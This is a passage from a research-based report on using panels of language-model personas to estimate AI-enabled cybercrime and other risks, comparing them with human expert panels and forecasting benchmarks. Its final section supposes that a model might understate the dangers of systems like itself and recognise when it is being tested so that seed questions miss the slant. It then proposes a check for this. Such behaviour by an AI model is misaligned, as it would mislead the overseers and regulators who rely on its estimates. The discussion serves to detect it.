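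By the team's more generous count, this put AI just past the pilot's 42-minute problem, the second of its five levels. If "reliably" means nine times out of ten, as in the team's method paper, AI had certainly reached only the 7-minute level. In the human panel's model, the AI of late 2025 was likewise at the second of five levels on both benchmarks. The BountyBench scores were already out of date by then, so the team thought it had probably underestimated current AI. AI has improved a great deal since, and the upper levels may no longer be hypothetical.

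Once AI can solve every problem in a benchmark, the method cannot measure how further progress changes the risk. A model that only just solves them all gets the same risk estimate as a far stronger one, so the experts would have to start again with a harder benchmark.

Nobody seems to have compared either study's estimates with observed cybercrime, but one prediction should be large enough to test. The ransomware model predicts a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues think companies that track cybercrime would notice it. If no such rise appears, that would count against the model. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI, defences and policing are all changing at once. Public figures also mostly cover successful attacks, so they can't show whether criminals are making more attempts or succeeding more often.

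## Language models as members of expert panels

SaferAI's experts spent weeks on a single type of ransomware attack. For its eight other models of cybercrime, the organisation replaced human experts with language models because there were too few specialists. A panel of language models costs a few dollars and finishes in minutes, so an organiser can ask it hundreds of seed questions, far more than any human panel would agree to answer. The extra questions help only if a model that does well on them also judges risks well.

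### How a panel of language models works

*Scalable Delphi*, by Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz of the CISPA research centre in Germany, describes a Delphi study without human participants. An analyst writes a briefing with the question, the assumptions and the evidence. A program sends it to five copies of one language model, each with a different persona (a description of the expert to imitate). The cybercrime personas include a network defender with ten years' experience, a specialist in taking malicious software apart, and a compliance officer.

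Each copy returns an estimate with reasons. Another copy, the mediator, summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without revealing which persona gave which answer. The five personas then confirm or revise their estimates, and the program combines them. It uses the mean for most single numbers, the median where a few very high answers would distort the mean, and Cooke's equal-weight pool for quantiles.

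Lorenz and Fritz used this method to repeat SaferAI's ransomware panel in about 11 minutes. Doing so cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI study.

### Predicting withheld test scores

Nobody can check the panel's answers about risk, so Lorenz and Fritz tested it on the measured scores of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Two were Cybench and BountyBench, which SaferAI had used. In the third, CyberGym, an AI has to exploit known flaws in open-source software. They hid one score, showed the panel the others and asked it to estimate the hidden one. On Cybench, for example, the panel was given the scores of 19 AI systems and estimated the twentieth. These tests used a single round.

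| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error in percentage points (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the other systems' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlations for BountyBench overstate how well the panel forecasts, because the benchmark has three types of task and AI systems repair far more flaws than they detect. A forecaster who gave only the average for each type would reach a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panel's correlation was 0.71.

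When the researchers then removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmark from the briefing, the correlations fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. The negative figures are probably a side effect of hiding one score at a time, as in the early cross-validation tests that Cooke criticised. The average of the remaining scores is lowest when the hidden score is highest, so someone who always guesses that average has a correlation of exactly −1.

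The panel regained most of its accuracy when it was told which AI systems had taken the test, while a description of the benchmark made little difference. This suggests that the panel was mainly good at comparing a system with others of similar ability. For example, one persona estimated about 30% for GPT-4o because it expected the model to score below a Claude Opus model (38%) and above o3-mini (22.5%). On CyberGym, the panel's largest error was for a hidden system that had outperformed every system in the briefing. Risk panels often have to judge AI that is more capable than any existing system, which requires the kind of extrapolation at which this panel did worst.

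The panel's ranges were much less reliable than its best guesses. Depending on the benchmark, the personas' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. The personas gave the lowest and highest plausible values without stating a confidence level, so their overconfidence cannot be measured exactly. An analyst who treated these as 90% ranges would have been overconfident on every benchmark. This is a serious weakness in a risk model, which combines whole distributions and often gets most of its expected damage from their upper ends.

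### Comparisons with human panels

In SaferAI's pilot study, two groups of experts estimated how much AI would help criminals with malicious software, and their averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the more worried group by 5 points on average. Claude Opus 4.1's panel differed from that group by 12.8 points and generally gave higher estimates. Nobody knows which human group was right, so agreement with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

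The human and model panels differed most on a problem that some human experts thought had taken people a long time to solve without being especially difficult. The humans estimated the criminals' chance of success at 30% to 39% if AI could solve it, compared with 51% to 61% for the model panels. The models may have taken the listed solving time more literally as a measure of difficulty.

For the ransomware study, the model panels estimated probabilities close to the human experts', but some of their counts were not close. The table shows median answers for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark problems. The last column is the product of the other two and is only a rough total.

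| | Gangs | Attempts per gang per year | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 158,000 |

The two model panels' totals differ by a factor of about 19, and their written reasons don't explain the difference. Both panels listed the same obstacles to new gangs, such as the police and a crowded criminal market. Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 human and model explanations by 11 patterns of reasoning. These patterns explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates after accounting for the panel and the question. Plausible reasons are therefore a poor guide to whether a model's estimate is reasonable.

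#### An ambiguous question about ransoms

One question was about the average ransom. The experts' worksheet listed a payment of $550,000 when a victim pays and a payment rate of 30%, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack if attacks without payment count as zero. The human panel answered with the average among victims who pay, but in each model panel, four of the five personas started from $165,000.

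The models' reading was defensible, since the worksheet supported both readings. When the researchers specified that they wanted the amount for victims who pay, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Opus 4.1's panel started close to the human figures but reached 1.7 times the human median at the highest level.

This is a good reason to test questions on a model panel before paying human experts. The ambiguous answers were far below the starting figure of $550,000, so an analyst could have noticed the problem without a human panel for comparison. Finding the cause was harder because the $165,000 appeared only in the intermediate reasoning that Opus 4.1 produced before its answer, not in its written reasons.

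The second round also made the problem worse. One Opus 4.1 persona had read the question as the organisers intended and answered $575,000. After the mediator's summary, it lowered its answer to $275,000, with the comment "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom". Dalkey had seen the same "pull of the median" in RAND's students.

#### Ice sheets

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the 2018 ice sheet study with GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 playing personas such as an Antarctic geophysicist and an ice sheet modeller. For 2050 on the 5 °C path, both model panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human figure. Opus 4.1's median was 2.6 times GPT-5.1's and closer to the human figure.

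The original study could have been in both models' training data, but if the models had simply reproduced its results, their answers should have been closer to those results.

The researchers then added a few years of measurements from after 2018 to the briefing, and GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. For 2300 on the 5 °C path, the median dropped from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. This shows that an organiser can easily update a model panel, but not that the update was sensible. The new measurements differed from the earlier trend by only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres per ice sheet, less than their margins of error, so it is hard to see why they should lower a forecast for 2300 by a fifth. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change was right.

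### Why more personas add little

The personas are supposed to supply the variety of a human panel. In the first round of the ransomware study, answers differed on average by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the pilot study's estimates by only two or three points.

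A second round therefore makes a model panel look almost unanimous without resolving the main source of disagreement. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread of first-round answers and at differences between models. Dalkey's results similarly supported using the first-round spread in human panels.

Adding personas can't correct an error that comes from the model they share. If the errors of any two panel members have a correlation of ρ, averaging n members reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent members:

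n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If we assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.8 between personas, five personas are equivalent to 1.2 independent experts, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.25. Using models from different companies should lower the correlation, but perhaps not by much, because these models learn from many of the same texts. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, which come from different companies, started from the same figure for ransoms and gave nearly the same low figure for sea level in 2050.

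### Simulated experts in SaferAI's models

Murray and colleagues simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas. They instructed each persona to work through the benchmark problem step by step before giving an estimate and a range. They used only one round because a second had not noticeably improved the answers in early experiments.

The team compared these simulated experts with the human panel on the ransomware scenario. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated estimates of counts and costs were up to 70% lower. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 9% of the human figure. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of how much AI raises the total risk were more than ten times the simulated ones.

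The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. They sometimes estimated a smaller effect for AI that could solve harder problems, which makes little sense because the instructions stated that this AI could solve all the easier problems too. The human experts' distributions had longer upper tails for more capable AI, reflecting greater uncertainty about systems nobody had yet seen, but the simulated experts' distributions did not.

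In two of the scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms, the simulated experts' figures imply that the AI of late 2025 reduced the risk. This is partly because the simulated experts judged that unreliable AI tools could hinder an attacker. Murray and colleagues also attribute the result to the shape of the ranges. In the earlier example, a best guess of 10 gangs with fitted limits of 1 and 61 gives a mean of 17. If a simulated expert gives limits of 5 and 15 instead, the mean falls to 10 and the expected damage drops by about 40%, even though the best guess is still 10.

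One cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values. This kind of review can find absurd numbers, but it may miss a modest bias in all of them. Murray and colleagues accept that such a bias may have made their totals too low.

Scaling up every language model's estimates would be the wrong way to correct for this. Sonnet 4.5 gave lower counts than the human experts, but Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave nearly six times as many gangs as the experts did at the highest level of AI ability. The model may not be the only cause, because the two studies worded their instructions differently. An organiser therefore can't assume that the bias found with one model and one set of instructions will apply to another.

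### How well AI systems forecast in late 2026

Forecasting tournaments provide much stronger evidence that AI systems can produce good probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

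FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mainly require looking up data. It also argues that AI systems may be copying market prices. Good Judgment sells the services of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but copying would be a serious problem for risk panels because most of their questions have no market prices to copy.

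The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids some of these problems by having professional forecasters answer the same new questions as AI systems and hiding their forecasts from the AI. Its score is

100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are those given to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team's average score was −20, meaning that its probabilities for the actual outcomes were typically 18% lower than the professionals'. In spring 2026 the score was −1.25. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest figure as −0.26, far too small to show that the professionals were still better. Four of the ten professionals nevertheless outscored every individual AI system.

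The AI team in these comparisons consisted of the ten systems that did best on other questions. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08. Choosing good members therefore mattered far more than having many, which supports Cooke's argument for testing experts before combining their judgments.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, changed his mind during the year about how close AI was to skilled humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he still compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict tests, and notes that AI systems are sometimes too confident in their own reasoning.

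#### Questions the tournaments leave out

Most questions in these tournaments are resolved within weeks or months. As with prediction markets, good results on them are weak evidence of accuracy in forecasts for 2100 or in estimates of very small probabilities.

Risk panels also ask many conditional questions, such as how likely a gang is to succeed if AI can solve a certain problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that FRI had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected better measurements within months.

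Forecasts of cause and effect are harder still to test, because researchers can observe what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. FRI therefore uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again, so they can observe both outcomes and score a forecast of the difference. A seed question about AI's effect on crime would need a similar comparison, but researchers can't observe the same year of cybercrime both with and without AI.

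AI progress has also been an exception to the good record. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one. Forecasts of AI risk depend heavily on AI progress, so a weak record on this subject is a particular concern.

### Do cheap panels ease the seed question problem?

With hundreds of seeds, an organiser could measure a model's calibration far more precisely than a human expert's. Ten seeds are too few to detect an expert whose 90% ranges miss 20% of the true values, but with 300 independent seeds that expert's calibration score would be below 0.00001. An organiser could also test whether a model is better calibrated on probabilities than on counts, or on one subject than another, and repeat these tests on each new version.

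But 300 seed questions rarely provide 300 independent tests, because scores on different AI benchmarks tend to rise together. Calleo shows that the effective number of seeds approaches a ceiling if an organiser keeps adding questions from the same narrow field.

#### Answers the model may have seen

A language model may have access to the answers to many more seed questions than the few a human expert may have read. Its training data may include almost everything published before the cutoff date, and a search tool gives it access to later results.

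Lorenz and Fritz checked whether GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were recalling benchmark scores from their training data. BountyBench and CyberGym appeared after that data ended, but an early version of Cybench appeared before, so the researchers asked both models for the Cybench scores without showing them any other results. The average errors were 18.9 and 13.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test. On scores published after the training data ended, the errors were only slightly larger than in the main test. Memory alone therefore doesn't explain the good results.

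These checks apply only to the models and benchmarks in the study. Two of the other models the researchers tried came out after all three benchmarks, so they may have memorised the answers. A fixed set of seeds will become unusable as newer models learn from newer texts. Organisers need unpublished results or questions about the near future, which are just as scarce for model panels as for human ones.

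#### Weights from the wrong questions

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, show the benefits and limits of seed questions for a panel of models. They took exam questions from two public benchmarks, used a fifth of them as seeds, and gave more weight to models that had assigned high probabilities to the right answers. Their scoring rule was simpler than Cooke's but based on the same idea.

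On the harder benchmark, a panel of three strong models got 88.0% of the remaining questions right with these weights and 86.0% with equal weights. A mixed panel of seven models got 87.8% right with these weights and 83.8% with equal weights, but the best single model got 88.0%. Weighting helped mainly by limiting the effect of weaker models. The models may have seen these public questions in training.

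More importantly, the seeds and targets in this experiment came from the same exams. In AI risk, a model can be tested on how well it estimates benchmark scores, but it then has to estimate what criminals will do with the abilities those scores measure. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarcer as criminals adopt it, so trials with human participants may become the only way to measure its effect. Those trials are slow and expensive, even if a model can answer questions about them cheaply.

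### AI systems as judges of AI risk

The companies that make the leading language models have a financial interest in low estimates of AI risk, and they also decide how to train those models. The comparisons with human panels were not designed to look for a bias towards low estimates, and they show no consistent one, since one of Anthropic's two models gave higher estimates than the humans and the other gave lower ones.

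A more immediate danger is that panels are cheap enough for a company to run one twenty times, at $11 each, with different models, personas and wordings, and publish only the lowest estimate. In the ransomware study, switching from Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.1 would have reduced the expected number of attacks by about 95%. Cooke and Goossens's rule of agreeing on the method before seeing the result would help. The company and its regulator could fix the model versions, the instructions and the number of runs in advance, include models from competitors, and publish every answer.

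Training could also conceivably lead a model to understate the dangers of systems like itself. Seed questions might not reveal this, because a model can often distinguish questions with checkable answers from those without. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that models recognise when they are being tested. Human experts can recognise seed questions too, and some work for AI companies. But panellists from different employers are unlikely to all slant their answers in the same direction, whereas five personas on one model would share any slant the model had.

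An organiser could look for such a slant by asking each question twice, once about criminals with access to an AI and once about criminals who have hired a human specialist with the same skills. Some difference would be reasonable, since an AI is cheaper and can work for many gangs at once. But if a model's estimates implied that the AI would help much less than the specialist, and the model could not give a good reason, its estimates of AI risk would deserve little trust.
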